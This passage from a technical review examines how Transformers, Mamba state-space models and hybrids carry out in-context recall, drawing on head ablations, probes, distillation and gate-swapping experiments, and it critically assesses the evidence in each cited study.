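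The samples are small, and the 9 failures at 256 tokens combine several model sizes and training settings. Boesch and Wee report a similar benefit in language models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters that they converted from Transformers, but those models did no better than chance on tokens outside the range used to train recall.

### What one failed model can show

Aquino-Michaels examined mLSTMs that had failed to learn noisy recall. Most answered about 3% of queries correctly. But a linear probe, given the model's memory and the key vector under which it had stored a pair, recovered the right value 52% of the time. With the key vector of a different pair, the probe succeeded only 5% of the time. The failed models had stored about half the associations in a form that a probe could read, but had not learned to retrieve them.

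He also tested a training aid that adjusts the memory each time the model reads from it, so that a few strong directions do not drown out the rest. With the original schedule, the aid raised the number of successful runs from 3 of 16 to 9. When he instead kept the learning rate constant and gradually removed the aid towards the end of training, 12 of 16 runs finished as ordinary mLSTMs with accuracy above 95%. The ordinary architecture can therefore represent a solution that the original training found in only 3 runs. Adding the aid after training did not rescue any of the 12 failed models that were at chance.

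Patching one of the failed models could show that that model does not use what it has stored, but not that mLSTMs can't, because other runs with the same architecture do. The same caution applies to the models that failed AR in the experiments of Aryaman Arora and colleagues. A claim about an architecture needs either a proof or evidence from many training runs.

### The gap at small widths

Better tuning does not remove the whole gap with Transformers. Even with their finer grid, Okpekpe and Orvieto report a sizable difference at small widths, for example in Hyena. With 16 pairs in 256 tokens, a one-layer Mamba solved the task at a width of 64, while a one-layer Hyena needed a width of 1,024. A two-layer Transformer solved even the hardest setting at a width of 64.

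Memory limits can also affect training much as theory predicts. Cooper and colleagues studied hybrid models with a fixed memory budget on a task that requires retrieving a token from a set distance back and then retaining it. They proved that an attention layer followed by an SSM can do this with little memory, while the reverse order needs far more. In training, the attention-first order consistently reached perfect accuracy, while the next best stayed below 0.5.

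The formula of Koren and colleagues roughly estimates when capacity limits Mamba's recall. At a width of 64, with Mamba's usual state size and the standard vocabulary, it predicts an accuracy of about 92% for 16 pairs and 25% for 64 pairs. If the formula is roughly right, a better learning rate could greatly improve accuracy on 16 pairs, but no learning rate would let a Mamba of that width match a Transformer on 64 pairs.

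## Retrieval heads in pretrained Transformers, Mamba models and hybrids

Most of the internal evidence so far comes from models with one to three layers, trained on a single task. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) looked for the source of the recall gap in pretrained language models with seven and eight billion parameters. They concluded that Transformers and SSMs retrieve in the same two steps, and that the gap comes from a few heads in which SSMs carry out those steps less precisely.

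The study covers four models. Llama-3.1-8B is a Transformer, and Falcon-Mamba-7B consists of original Mamba layers. Llamba-8B has Mamba-2 layers, and its developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, a method called distillation. Zamba-2-7B is a hybrid with six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer.

### Heads in a model without attention

Mamba has no attention heads, but its layers also compute weighted sums over earlier tokens. Both kinds of layer therefore fit the same form:

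yᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, with j running from 1 to i

In attention, Mᵢⱼ is the attention weight wᵢⱼ, and xⱼ is the value vector. In Mamba, Mᵢⱼ is the product Cᵢᵀ Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁ Bⱼ, which also governs the gradient.

Mamba never builds the matrix M when it runs, but an experimenter can reconstruct it, plot it next to an attention map and block individual entries.

The units differ in size, however. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, each carrying vectors of 128 numbers. In the original Mamba, every channel (a single dimension of the layer's input) has its own matrix, so a Falcon-Mamba layer has 8,192 very small heads. Mamba-2 groups channels into fewer, larger heads.

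Attention and SSM heads also weight tokens differently. Suppose a query vector has a dot product of 4 with the right key vector and 2 with a wrong one. Ignoring the scaling by √d, attention exponentiates these values, so it weights the right token e², or about 7.4, times as heavily as the wrong one. A Mamba-2 head with no fading would use the dot products directly, so the ratio would be 2. This comparison is not in the paper, but it shows why singling out one token might be harder for an SSM head.

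### Gathering and aggregating

Bick and colleagues illustrate the two steps with an MMLU question about the central node of 802.11 wireless operations. The options are A. WPA, B. Access Point, C. WAP and D. Access Port, and the model has to answer with a letter. It must know that the answer is an access point and also find which letter the prompt gave to that option.

First, a gather head condenses each option into the newline that ends it. For the second option, the head attends from that newline to the option's tokens, so the vector at the newline contains both "B" and "Access Point". Then, in a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to the four newlines. It gives most of its attention weight to the newline after "Access Point" and copies the letter B from there, much as an induction head copies from the value token.

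Earlier work had found such heads in Transformers. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) described "content gatherer" and "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Transformer. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than 5% of a Transformer's heads were critical for retrieval. Bick and colleagues argue that the correct-letter heads also look up things other than letters, and that the heads Wu and colleagues treated as one kind divide into the two roles. Of the three groups, Bick and colleagues were the first to look for these roles in SSMs.

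### From layers to single heads

To find the heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers one at a time from the end of each model. Average accuracy on six knowledge tasks, which need little retrieval from the prompt, declined steadily. MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat, then collapsed when they removed one specific layer. They called the model up to and including that layer the minimal model. For Llama, it has about 4 billion parameters and ends at layer 17, counting from 0.

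Next they removed one layer at a time from the minimal model, restoring each before removing the next. Two layers, 16 and 17, were critical for MMLU. They then disabled the heads in these layers one at a time to find the few that mattered, removed all the others from both layers, and tested the resulting model. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 25.

| Kept in the two critical layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
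|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate heads | 66.32 | 58.92 | 52.26 |
| Aggregate heads only | 24.36 | 42.17 | 35.91 |
| Gather heads only | 25.59 | 38.02 | 39.39 |
| Neither | 25.56 | 29.82 | 24.98 |

In Llama, a single head gathers (head 22 of layer 16, or L16H22) and another aggregates (head 24 of layer 17, or L17H24). Removing L16H22 lowers the MMLU score from 66.32% to 24.36% but barely changes the average score on knowledge tasks, which goes from 39.09% to 39.18%.

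The effect is this large partly because of the pruning. L16H22 was the only head left in its layer, so removing it left layer 16 with no attention. The stable knowledge score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the pruned model had already lost most of its measurable knowledge and its score had little room to fall. Guessing would average about 33%, since four of the six tasks normally offer four options and the other two offer two.

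In the SSMs, removing only one of the two steps left accuracy well above chance, so other components, presumably in the intact earlier layers, must be able to do part of either step. Bick and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as near-random for all three models, but that description fits Llama much better than the other two.

Their best evidence for the two steps comes from restricting what the surviving heads can attend to. They let the gather heads move information only within an option and the aggregate heads read only from the last token of each option, and all three models kept their accuracy. So in Falcon-Mamba, the association between a letter and its option must be present at the newlines before the aggregate layer, because that layer can't get it from anywhere else.

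### Removing heads from complete models

Bick and colleagues also tested the two Llama heads in the full 32-layer model. The prompt was a made-up dictionary with lines such as "scallops:84", followed by a request for one key's value. With 20 pairs, the intact model scored 85.6%, compared with 76% without L16H22 and 62% without L17H24. The aggregate head mattered more as the dictionary grew. Both heads clearly contribute, but the model still finds most of the values with either one removed.

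The figures above come from prompts that end in "is", with no space before the answer. When the prompts ended with a space, which is the more natural format, removing one head made a similar difference only with much longer dictionaries. Bick and colleagues suspect that the model then uses more heads for the task.

They then ranked all heads by how much accuracy on the dictionary task fell without each one, and removed the top-ranked heads from the complete models. In Zamba-2, they removed only attention heads. SWDE tests how well a model extracts facts from web pages.

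| Model | Heads removed | MMLU | SWDE | Knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 68.1 | 90.8 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 38.7 | 74.0 | 64.4 |
| Llamba-8B | 0 | 60.7 | 20.0 | 69.1 |
| Llamba-8B | 30 | 58.1 | 18.1 | 68.2 |
| Zamba-2-7B | 0 | 65.1 | 91.7 | 70.6 |
| Zamba-2-7B | 30 | 54.0 | 43.7 | 67.3 |

Here the models' knowledge is still intact, so the contrast between MMLU and the knowledge tasks is more informative than it was after pruning. The effect of removing heads also depends on the question format. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, removing 30 heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 54.9% to 47.9%. When the same questions were presented as a chat, its score fell from 84.3% to 53.6%.

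The comparison has no row for randomly chosen heads. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) include that control in *Beyond Semantics*. Their prompts repeat one token at intervals among random tokens and end with that token. They measured the probability a model gives to the tokens that followed the earlier occurrences. In four Transformers, they disabled the 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads that behaved most like induction heads. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this reduced the probability more than disabling random heads did.

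For recurrent models they ranked channels by the score

s = average of |u · ∂ log p / ∂u|

where u is the channel's output and p is the probability of the correct token. The product inside the bars estimates how much log p would change if u were zero. The score therefore finds channels on which the answer depends, whether or not they take part in retrieval.

Removing the top 5% of channels cut the recall signal by 98% in a small Mamba and by 93% in a version of Falcon-Mamba, while removing a random 5% cut it by 6% and 11%. The pattern did not hold at 1%. In Falcon-Mamba, for example, removing the top-ranked channels cut the signal by 11%, while removing random ones cut it by 36%. These results support the existence of a specialised subset of channels, but one much larger than the four gathering and four aggregating channels in the pruned Falcon-Mamba. Bajaj and colleagues say they do not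 claim that such channels correspond one to one with induction heads.

### What "smoother" attention means

Bick and colleagues attribute the SSMs' weakness to the shape of the matrix M. In their plots, Llama's aggregate head concentrates on the newlines, while the corresponding Mamba heads also give weight to neighbouring tokens. They call the Mamba patterns smoother but report no measure of smoothness, such as the share of weight on the correct newline, and their numerical evidence is indirect.

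The minimal Llama reaches 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, Llamba needs two to reach 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needs four to reach 86%. But each Falcon-Mamba head is a single channel, so the four together carry only 4 numbers per token, compared with 128 for one Llama head. The higher count is therefore weak evidence that aggregation is more spread out in Falcon-Mamba.

Llamba-8B also declines slowly as heads are removed, which Bick and colleagues take as a sign that many weak heads do the same job. This fits the MMLU results, but on SWDE the model started at 20.0%, so it had little retrieval to lose. Llamba-3B did not decline slowly at first. Removing ten heads cut its MMLU score from 52.5% to 42.6%, a steeper drop than in the Llama of the same size, which fell from 60.3% to 53.1%.

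The published ranking of heads also appears to contain an error. The text names L17H24 and L17H27 as the strong heads of Llama-3.1-8B, but the list of its 50 most important heads includes none from layer 17. All the head numbers in the list are below 24, so it probably belongs to Llama-3.2-3B, which has 24 heads per layer. If the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B used this list, they removed the wrong heads. The result for Llama-3.2-3B would still be valid. Removing 30 heads lowered its MMLU score from 60.3% to 29.9%, but its knowledge average only from 60.5% to 58.0%.

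Restricting the heads to block leakage onto neighbouring tokens left the SSMs' MMLU scores unchanged, which suggests that the leakage was not lowering their accuracy. A restricted head could still divide its weight too evenly among the four newlines.

### Repairing an SSM with attention

If poor aggregation causes the gap, improving aggregation should close it. Hybrid models are a natural test, and they have become common. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Granite-4.0-H and Qwen3.5 among the hybrid families released in 2025 and 2026.

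In Zamba-2-7B, Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads at the last position of the prompt only, so the heads could still gather information at earlier positions but could not retrieve the answer. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, a loss of about three quarters of the accuracy above chance, while the average on knowledge tasks stayed at 70%. The intact Mamba-2 layers did not make up for the loss. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found a more extreme result in the hybrids RecurrentGemma and Jamba. Retrieval accuracy dropped to 0% when they disabled attention, but stayed nearly perfect when they kept just 15% of the attention heads.

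Bick and colleagues also trained each layer of a Llamba-8B separately to reproduce the output of the matching Llama layer, then put the layers together without training the whole model. The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge tasks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. To try to repair this gap, they swapped in the original Llama layers one at a time. Most swaps made little difference or did harm, but swapping in layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%. Replacing only head L17H24 raised it to 44%, and replacing L17H27 as well matched the whole layer's 50%.

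Two heads account for everything that layer 17 contributes, and they close half of the gap. This is strong evidence about where this particular model fails, but limited evidence about SSMs in general, because the normally trained Llamba-8B scores 60.7% on MMLU without attention. Training the layers together raised MMLU by more than the attention heads did.

Replacing a Mamba head with an attention head also adds a KV-cache, as well as selecting more sharply. A higher score after the swap could therefore mean either that the Mamba head was limited by its memory or that it failed to focus. Bick and colleagues themselves attribute the weak heads to the fixed-size state.

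### Choosing which heads to keep

In a follow-up, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) used the diagnosis to design hybrids. They ranked the heads of a Transformer by ablation on the dictionary task, kept the highest-ranked ones, replaced the rest with a variant of Mamba-2 and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original. They trained the whole model together, so the objection to the assembled Llamba does not apply.

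For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads, the results were as follows.

| Attention heads kept | MMLU | SWDE | Dictionary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2 | 27.7 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 40.3 | 66.0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 42.1 | 71.1 | 99.0 |
| 20 | 43.0 | 72.5 | 99.3 |
| 512, original model | 46.0 | 78.6 | 99.3 |

With ten heads, the hybrid's average over five retrieval-heavy tasks was 95% of the original's, compared with 49% for the version without attention. This average favours the method because it includes the dictionary task, which was also used to choose the heads. Without that task, the figures would be 93% and 66%, so selection does not explain all of the improvement. Knowledge scores matched the original's with or without attention, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results.

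The choice of heads matters more than their number. Designers usually place attention in whole layers at regular intervals. Keeping all 96 heads in layers 1, 6 and 11 preserved 82% of the original model's average retrieval score, while keeping the 96 heads in layers 4, 9 and 14 preserved 95.5%. Layers 4 and 9 contain two of the most important retrieval heads. A set of ten low-ranked heads would have been a cleaner comparison, but the published tables do not include one.

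Bick and colleagues then kept the top 20 heads and shrank the recurrent state from 64 to 8 entries per channel. This lowered the average retrieval score from 96% to 90% of the original model's, and accuracy on the dictionary task from 99.3% to 90.0%. They conclude that large states in pure SSMs often compensate for missing retrieval heads. The drops also mean that the recurrent layers still help with recall. In the hybrid with 20 attention heads, disabling any one of five recurrent heads, out of 492, pushed dictionary accuracy below 70%.

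All of these models have fewer than 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may spread retrieval over more heads. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to whole layers instead of individual heads. It sets the query and key weights of one attention layer at a time to zero, which makes the layer average over all earlier tokens, and ranks the layers by the resulting loss on three retrieval benchmarks. It classifies the top quarter as retrieval layers.

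### What the recurrent layers contribute

Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention. Their ablations show that attention is necessary but do not show whether the recurrent layers are necessary too. Zeng and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. Each prompt contained a dictionary of eight pairs and a question such as "What is the value of mango?"

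Qwen3.5-0.8B and Granite 4.0-1B, the smallest models of their families, each had at least 99% accuracy. Disabling the recurrent layers just before the attention layer that performs the lookup, while leaving all the attention layers intact, reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0% in Granite 4.0-1B.

To find out what those layers do, Zeng and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They took the output of the corresponding recurrent layers at the last token of the first prompt and inserted it into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Inserting only the recurrent state from just before the last token worked equally well. The layers mainly affect the attention head's query vector. When the query vector was computed without them, the head attended to the right entry in only about half of the prompts,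 but when the key vectors were computed without them, it still did so every time.

The wording of the prompt helps explain this division of labour. In AR, the last token is the key, so the model can compute a query vector directly from it. Here the last token is a formatting mark a few tokens after "mango", so the model has to carry the word forward before attention can look it up. A fixed-size state can do this easily because it only has to remember one recent word. Removing these layers did not reduce accuracy in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, because later attention layers compensated.

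Attention still performs the lookup, as Bick and colleagues found. But their two steps don't explain what determines which item the aggregate head looks up. In these hybrids, the recurrent layers provide that information.

### Where hybrids still trail Transformers

Hybrids do not always match Transformers, even though they include attention. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers, Mamba models and hybrids with about 150 million parameters on two synthetic tasks.

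In the first task, the model sees two tokens from earlier in the input and must reproduce the three that followed them. Hybrids learned this fastest, with about a tenth of the examples pure SSMs needed. Inserting one attention block after every four Mamba blocks was enough to greatly improve on pure Mamba. After training on inputs of up to 100 tokens, the hybrids with the most attention remained almost perfect on inputs up to about ten times that length.

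The second task requires two associations. The model sees one token, must find it among 200 earlier ones, and then output a special token that identifies its position. Transformers with rotary position encoding reached 95% accuracy after about 7 million examples, and hybrids after about 12 million. Pure SSMs did not reach that accuracy within 20 million examples, regardless of state size.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute the hybrids' slow learning to a structure that appears in models with SSM layers. In all of these models, the learned vectors for neighbouring positions ended up close together, and in pure SSMs they formed a spiral. Transformers developed no such structure. But a Transformer without position encoding also lacked it and took as long to learn as the hybrids, so something else can cause the same delay. The explanation is also based on inspecting the vectors. An experiment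 that prevented the structure from forming would show whether it slows learning.

### The same mechanism or different ones

Bick and colleagues found the same mechanism in Transformers and SSMs, while Arora and colleagues found direct retrieval in most of the SSMs they trained on AR. Bick and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the setup, because models of up to three layers trained on synthetic tasks may develop mechanisms that pretrained language models don't use.

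The two tasks call for different solutions. In AR, the value comes right after the key, so Mamba's short convolution can link them within one layer. An MMLU option can be a dozen tokens or longer, too long for a width-four convolution to span, and its newline is a convenient place to store a summary. A model with 64 layers also has less need to fit both steps into one layer. Among the small models, Mamba switched to two-layer induction on Associative Treecall when it had no convolution, which shows that the mechanism can change with the task and the available components.

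The claim that SSMs converge on the Transformer's mechanism is supported by fewer models than it seems. Llamba-8B was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer, and its gather and aggregate heads are in layers 16 and 17, as Llama's are, so it may have copied the mechanism from Llama. Falcon-Mamba is the only pure SSM in the study that was trained independently, and the evidence that it uses this mechanism comes from testing a pruned model on one benchmark.

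The two groups also used different methods. Arora and colleagues patched vectors between layers, while Bick and colleagues removed heads and restricted what the rest could read. In Falcon-Mamba, the restriction on the aggregate heads implies storage between layers, but only for multiple-choice questions. For dictionary lookup, which is much closer to AR, Bick and colleagues measured how much each head mattered but did not establish where an SSM stores the association. Pretrained Mamba models could therefore use newlines for MMLU and still retrieve short pairs in a single layer.

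The 2026 revision by Arora and colleagues removes much of the conflict by describing Mamba as performing induction too, though partly by widening the definition of induction. Both groups now say Mamba first links two pieces of information and then retrieves the answer. They still disagree about whether the link passes from one layer to the next or stays inside a single layer's state. Patching Falcon-Mamba's vectors between layers 35 and 36, where its critical channels are, could help settle this if done separately on multiple-choice questions and on plain lists of pairs.

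## Mamba's failure when the question comes first

Pretrained Mamba models do much worse than Transformers even when the question comes first. The memory-limit argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the question comes last. A model that reads a phone book before it gets a name has to keep every entry. If the prompt starts by naming Jane Doe, the model only has to keep her ten digits, about 33 bits, and its state could in principle hold the whole book thousands of times over. Mamba's selection gates should suit this case well, since they let a layer write strongly at some tokens and pass over others. Yarden and colleagues (2026) intervened on the gates of two pretrained Mamba models to find out why they do worse.

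### The phone book in both orders

Waleffe and colleagues had already tested their 8-billion-parameter models with the question first and with the question last. With the question last, the Transformer answered almost perfectly up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training inputs. Mamba and Mamba-2, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, began making mistakes on inputs of about 500 tokens. A Mamba-2 model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens failed beyond about 1,000. A hybrid with attention in only 4 of its 56 layers matched the Transformer and stayed perfect up to 5,500 tokens.

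The SSMs' wrong answers often shared several digits with the correct number, in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". So the models had stored some information about the entries, but not precisely enough to answer correctly.

In the reversed version, the prompt names the person before the phone book and asks for the number after it. Naming the person first helped the SSMs trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, but their accuracy still fell on books shorter than 4,096 tokens and was lower than the Transformer's. Waleffe and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble separating what to store exactly from what to forget. They also guess that fine-tuning on phone books would help, but they tested neither idea.

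### Reading the context twice

Simran Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, studied the effect of order more generally. In one of their tasks, a model reads two lists and has to output the token that appears in both:

> 7 11 17 16 4 6 9 * 8 1 5 6

The answer is 6. While the model reads the first list, nothing indicates which token will come up again, so it has to store all seven. If the shorter list came first, the model would have to store only four. Small Based models did better when the shorter list came first, and the difference tended to be larger in models with a small state.

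Reading both lists twice removes the problem. On the first reading, the model can store only the shorter list. On the second, it can check each token of the longer list against the stored tokens. Simran Arora and colleagues prove that a variant of Based can then solve the task with memory proportional to the length of the shorter list, whichever list comes first.

They applied the idea to pretrained models by repeating the document in the prompt, on six tasks that require retrieval from text. They report an average gain of 11.0 points over 16 recurrent models, but two of the 16 are Transformers. By their figures, the 14 recurrent models gained an average of 11.3 points and the two Transformers gained 9.3. The next table gives average scores for three models with 1.3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 50 billion tokens.

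| Model | Standard prompt | Repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.8 | 57.8 |
| Based | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Mamba | 34.7 | 46.5 |

Repetition raised Mamba's score by 11.8 points but reduced its deficit only from 13.1 points to 11.3.

Most of the gain therefore can't come from easing the limits of a fixed-size memory, because Transformers don't have one. Both the Transformer and the Mamba in the table improved most on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages that average only 152 tokens. Some of the improvement came from fewer irrelevant answers. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, the share of SQuAD answers unrelated to the text fell from 51% to 14%, although the model more often repeated the prompt instead of answering.

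*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports a similar effect in Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models when they answer without reasoning first. Repeating the prompt helped in 47 of 70 tests and hurt in none. The paper's explanation is that a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so in the second copy every part of the prompt can draw on every other part.

The experiment in *Just read twice* also changed both repetition and order, because the repeated prompts opened with the question and the standard ones did not. According to Arora's own summary of the paper, repeating everything appears to help more than repeating only the question, so order probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

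These results are compatible with those from the reversed phone book. By the second reading, the model has already seen the question, so its task is much the same as in Waleffe and colleagues' reversed version. In both experiments, the SSMs improved but remained behind the Transformers. The theorem gives how much memory a model with well-chosen weights would need, but a trained model may still fill its state with entries it could have skipped.

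### A marker on the right entry

Yarden and colleagues compared two versions of the reversed phone book that differ by one word. In the unmarked version, the entry that the model needs looks like all the others:

> Jane Doe: 3827954899

The marked version adds the word "target" in front of that entry and is otherwise the same. Both versions describe the task, show two example entries, name the person twice, then list the phone book and end with another request for the number.

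They tested the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 that Waleffe and colleagues had trained longest, and Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 that Mistral AI tuned to write code. Codestral-Mamba was more accurate, so its phone books had 400 entries in most experiments, compared with 150 for the other model. A 150-entry book is about 2,400 tokens long, at roughly 16 tokens per entry. This is well within the length of the 8-billion-parameter model's training inputs, so unfamiliar length can't explain its errors.

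As the phone book grew, accuracy declined steadily without the marker and much more slowly with it. On long books, the marker more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy. The model has to store the same ten digits in both versions, and the same entries come after them, so the marker doesn't change the memory requirement. It only makes the right entry easier to identify.

The marker "target" also makes its entry stand out, which may account for part of the benefit. Yarden and colleagues do not report testing a meaningless word in its place or putting the marker on a wrong entry. This matters little for their later experiments, which only need two nearly identical prompts with very different success rates.

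Memory isn't irrelevant here either, since a larger state would reduce the interference from entries that the gates wrongly let in.

### How the marker changes the state and the gates

A wrong answer could mean that the model never stored the number properly, or that it stored the number but failed to read it out. To tell these apart, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and probed each layer's recurrent state after the target entry and after later ones. In marked prompts, the probes identified the target's profession more accurately and in considerably earlier layers.

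Yarden and colleagues conclude that the failure is in storage, and that the model can read out what it has stored. The probes alone can't establish this, because they may have missed information that was stored but hard for them to extract. They were linear, and each had to learn about 21 million weights to cover a state of about a million numbers. But the probe results gave a good reason to look next at the gates, which control what enters the state.

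For each layer, Yarden and colleagues averaged the gate values (before the softplus function) at the digits of the target entry and subtracted the average at the digits of the other entries. A positive difference means the layer favours the correct number. With the marker, the difference was larger and appeared in earlier layers.

### Swapping and scaling the gates

The results so far show only that the marker, the contents of the state and the gates vary together. To test whether the gates cause the difference in accuracy, Yarden and colleagues ran each prompt with and without the marker and recorded the gate values at the target's ten digits. They then reran the unmarked prompt with the gate values from the marked run. Accuracy rose nearly to the level of marked prompts.

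The reverse swap also worked. Giving a marked prompt the gate values from the unmarked run lowered accuracy to that of unmarked prompts, even though the word "target" was still in the input. The marker's benefit therefore seems to depend on the gates at those ten tokens.

Although the swap covers only ten tokens, it replaces 71,680 gate values, because the 8-billion-parameter model has 56 layers with 128 heads each, and every head has its own gate. It doesn't change anything else that enters the layers, including the write and read vectors that each layer computes from the same tokens.

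A second experiment multiplied the existing gate values at the target's digits by a constant. Large enough factors raised accuracy on unmarked prompts close to 100%, above the accuracy with the marker. Factors below one reduced accuracy almost to zero.

A small calculation, with made-up values, shows how a larger gate helps. Take a head with A = −1 and a gate value of 0.01 at every digit. Each new token leaves e^−0.01, or 99%, of the old state in place and adds its own content with a weight of 0.01. After all ten digits, the first one's trace is

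0.01 × e^−0.09 ≈ 0.009

With gate values five times as large, it is

0.05 × e^−0.45 ≈ 0.032

The larger gates erase more of the first digit as the other nine arrive, but its trace still ends up about three and a half times as strong as with smaller gates. Later entries weaken the trace by the same factor in both cases, so this ratio doesn't change. But the gates can't be too large, because a value of 1 would leave a trace of only e^−9, or about 0.0001. Heads whose A is closer to zero can have larger gates.

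In the scaling experiment, the success with large factors is more informative than the failure with small ones. The failure would be expected on almost any theory, because a model that barely writes the number to its state can't recall it later. The success is more surprising because the state is the same size and all the other entries still pass through it, yet the model retains the number and reads it out. This is the best evidence that neither memory size nor readout prevents these models from answering.

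Scaling is not a practical fix, since the experimenter has to know where the answer is. The scaled values may also fall outside the gates' normal range. The swap avoids this second problem because the model produced the swapped values on a nearly identical prompt.

### When relevance reaches the gates

The gates could therefore select the right entry, but in unmarked prompts they don't open enough for it. A gate depends only on the token's representation, and the digit 3 in Jane Doe's number starts out with the same representation as a 3 in anyone else's. Before the gate can treat the two differently, earlier layers must match the name in the entry with the name in the question and pass the result on to the digits.

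To see how many layers this takes, Yarden and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell whether an entry was the target, using only the representation of its last digit. The probes succeeded after one or two layers in marked prompts, but reached full accuracy only after nearly ten in unmarked prompts.

In the marked prompts, the marker is more than ten tokens from the last digit. That is much further than a width-four convolution can reach in two layers, so the recurrent state must have carried the information across the entry. This step takes only a layer or two, so most of the delay in unmarked prompts probably comes from matching the name with a question hundreds or thousands of tokens back.

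They then trained probes on the gate values alone. Again, the target became distinguishable gradually, over about ten layers. This began near the layer where relevance first became readable in the representation, so the gates lagged behind the representations they are computed from. The same thing happened with and without the marker, but it started later without it.

To find out which layers need good gates, Yarden and colleagues repeated the swap in the first layer only, then in the first two, and so on up to all of them. Accuracy rose gradually across a continuous range of early-to-middle layers, and swapping the gates in later layers as well added little. When they replaced the digits' entire representations, the improvement followed almost the same curve. Replacing a representation also changes what a layer writes and reads, so the similar curves suggest that the gates account for most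 of the effect.

Together, these results suggest that Mamba fails because its gates pick out the right entry too late in the network. The layers that matter most for storing the number come fairly early, and in some of them the gates do not yet favour the right entry. The gates separate it clearly from the others only after many of the layers where this would have helped.

Only part of this account has causal support. The swaps show that the gates at the target's digits control accuracy, and that correcting just the early-to-middle ones yields most of the improvement. The evidence for the ten-layer delay comes from probes, which Yarden and colleagues treat as correlational. No experiment made relevance available earlier in an unmarked prompt without changing anything else. One could try this by taking the direction a successful probe has learned and adding it to the digits' representations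 in the first few layers. If the gates then opened and accuracy rose, the delay would be a cause of the failure.

Another weakness is that Yarden and colleagues always swapped the gates starting from the first layer. Once the early gates have raised accuracy to the level of marked prompts, the later ones can't add anything, even if they could have produced the same improvement alone. Swapping from the last layer backwards would show whether the early layers are necessary.

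### Training or design

Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the delay comes from Mamba's design or from how people train it. One argument for design is that a Mamba layer has to store the digits when it reads them. If its gates stay nearly closed then, the number is lost from that layer's state. Attention discards nothing, so it can select the right entry at the end of the prompt, when the question is close by. A Mamba gate also has no direct access to the question.

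Some of their own results point towards training, however. They report that relevance is perfectly readable in the representations throughout the range of layers where the swaps help. A gate is a linear function of that representation, followed by softplus, and the probes were linear too. Different weights could therefore have made the gates respond to relevance in those layers. This sits awkwardly with their summary, according to which the gates often act on a signal that "has not yet arrived". In the layers that matter most, the signal seems to have arrived in the representation, and the gates have not learned to use it. (The same gates also have to serve every other kind of text, so the best weights for phone books might do harm elsewhere.)

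Small trained models support the same reading. The Mamba models that Jelassi and colleagues trained on a lookup task generalised perfectly to longer strings when the query came first. The strings were short and the models were trained only on this kind of task, but the result shows that the architecture can use an early question when training rewards it.

Ordinary training may offer little such reward, as Blouir and colleagues argued. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) suggests a related reason. In its experiments, Mamba-2 learned to forget only if its training inputs held more information than its state could store, and the input length needed for this grew in proportion to the state size. A model with a very large state and training inputs of 4,096 tokens may never have needed to learn which tokens to leave out. This explanation remains a conjecture because the paper did not test it on the 8-billion-parameter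 model.

Fine-tuning on phone books with the question first, an experiment Waleffe and colleagues proposed in passing, would help here. If it made the early gates favour the right entry, and accuracy also rose, the delay would be largely a product of training. If accuracy stayed low, it would be worth trying a gate with access to more than the current token, an option Yarden and colleagues also mention. But a gate that depended on the recurrent state would prevent the layer from processing all tokens in parallel during training, at least with the methods that make Mamba fast.

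All of this evidence comes from looking up an entry in a synthetic list. Yarden and colleagues argue that failing such a simple task indicates a fundamental architectural bottleneck, but their own conclusion is weaker and allows for a training problem. Natural documents also contain more clues about what is relevant than a list of random digits does. A sentence about Galileo's move to Florence contains words that link it to a question about the move, often right next to the answer, so information about relevance might reach the gates sooner.

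Both models are versions of Mamba-2. *Mamba-3* (2026) changes the recurrence in several ways, including complex-valued state transitions, which make the updates more expressive. Yarden and colleagues expect Mamba-3 to behave similarly because its gates work on comparable principles. They could not test this because the only Mamba-3 models available to them were too small to do the task reliably.

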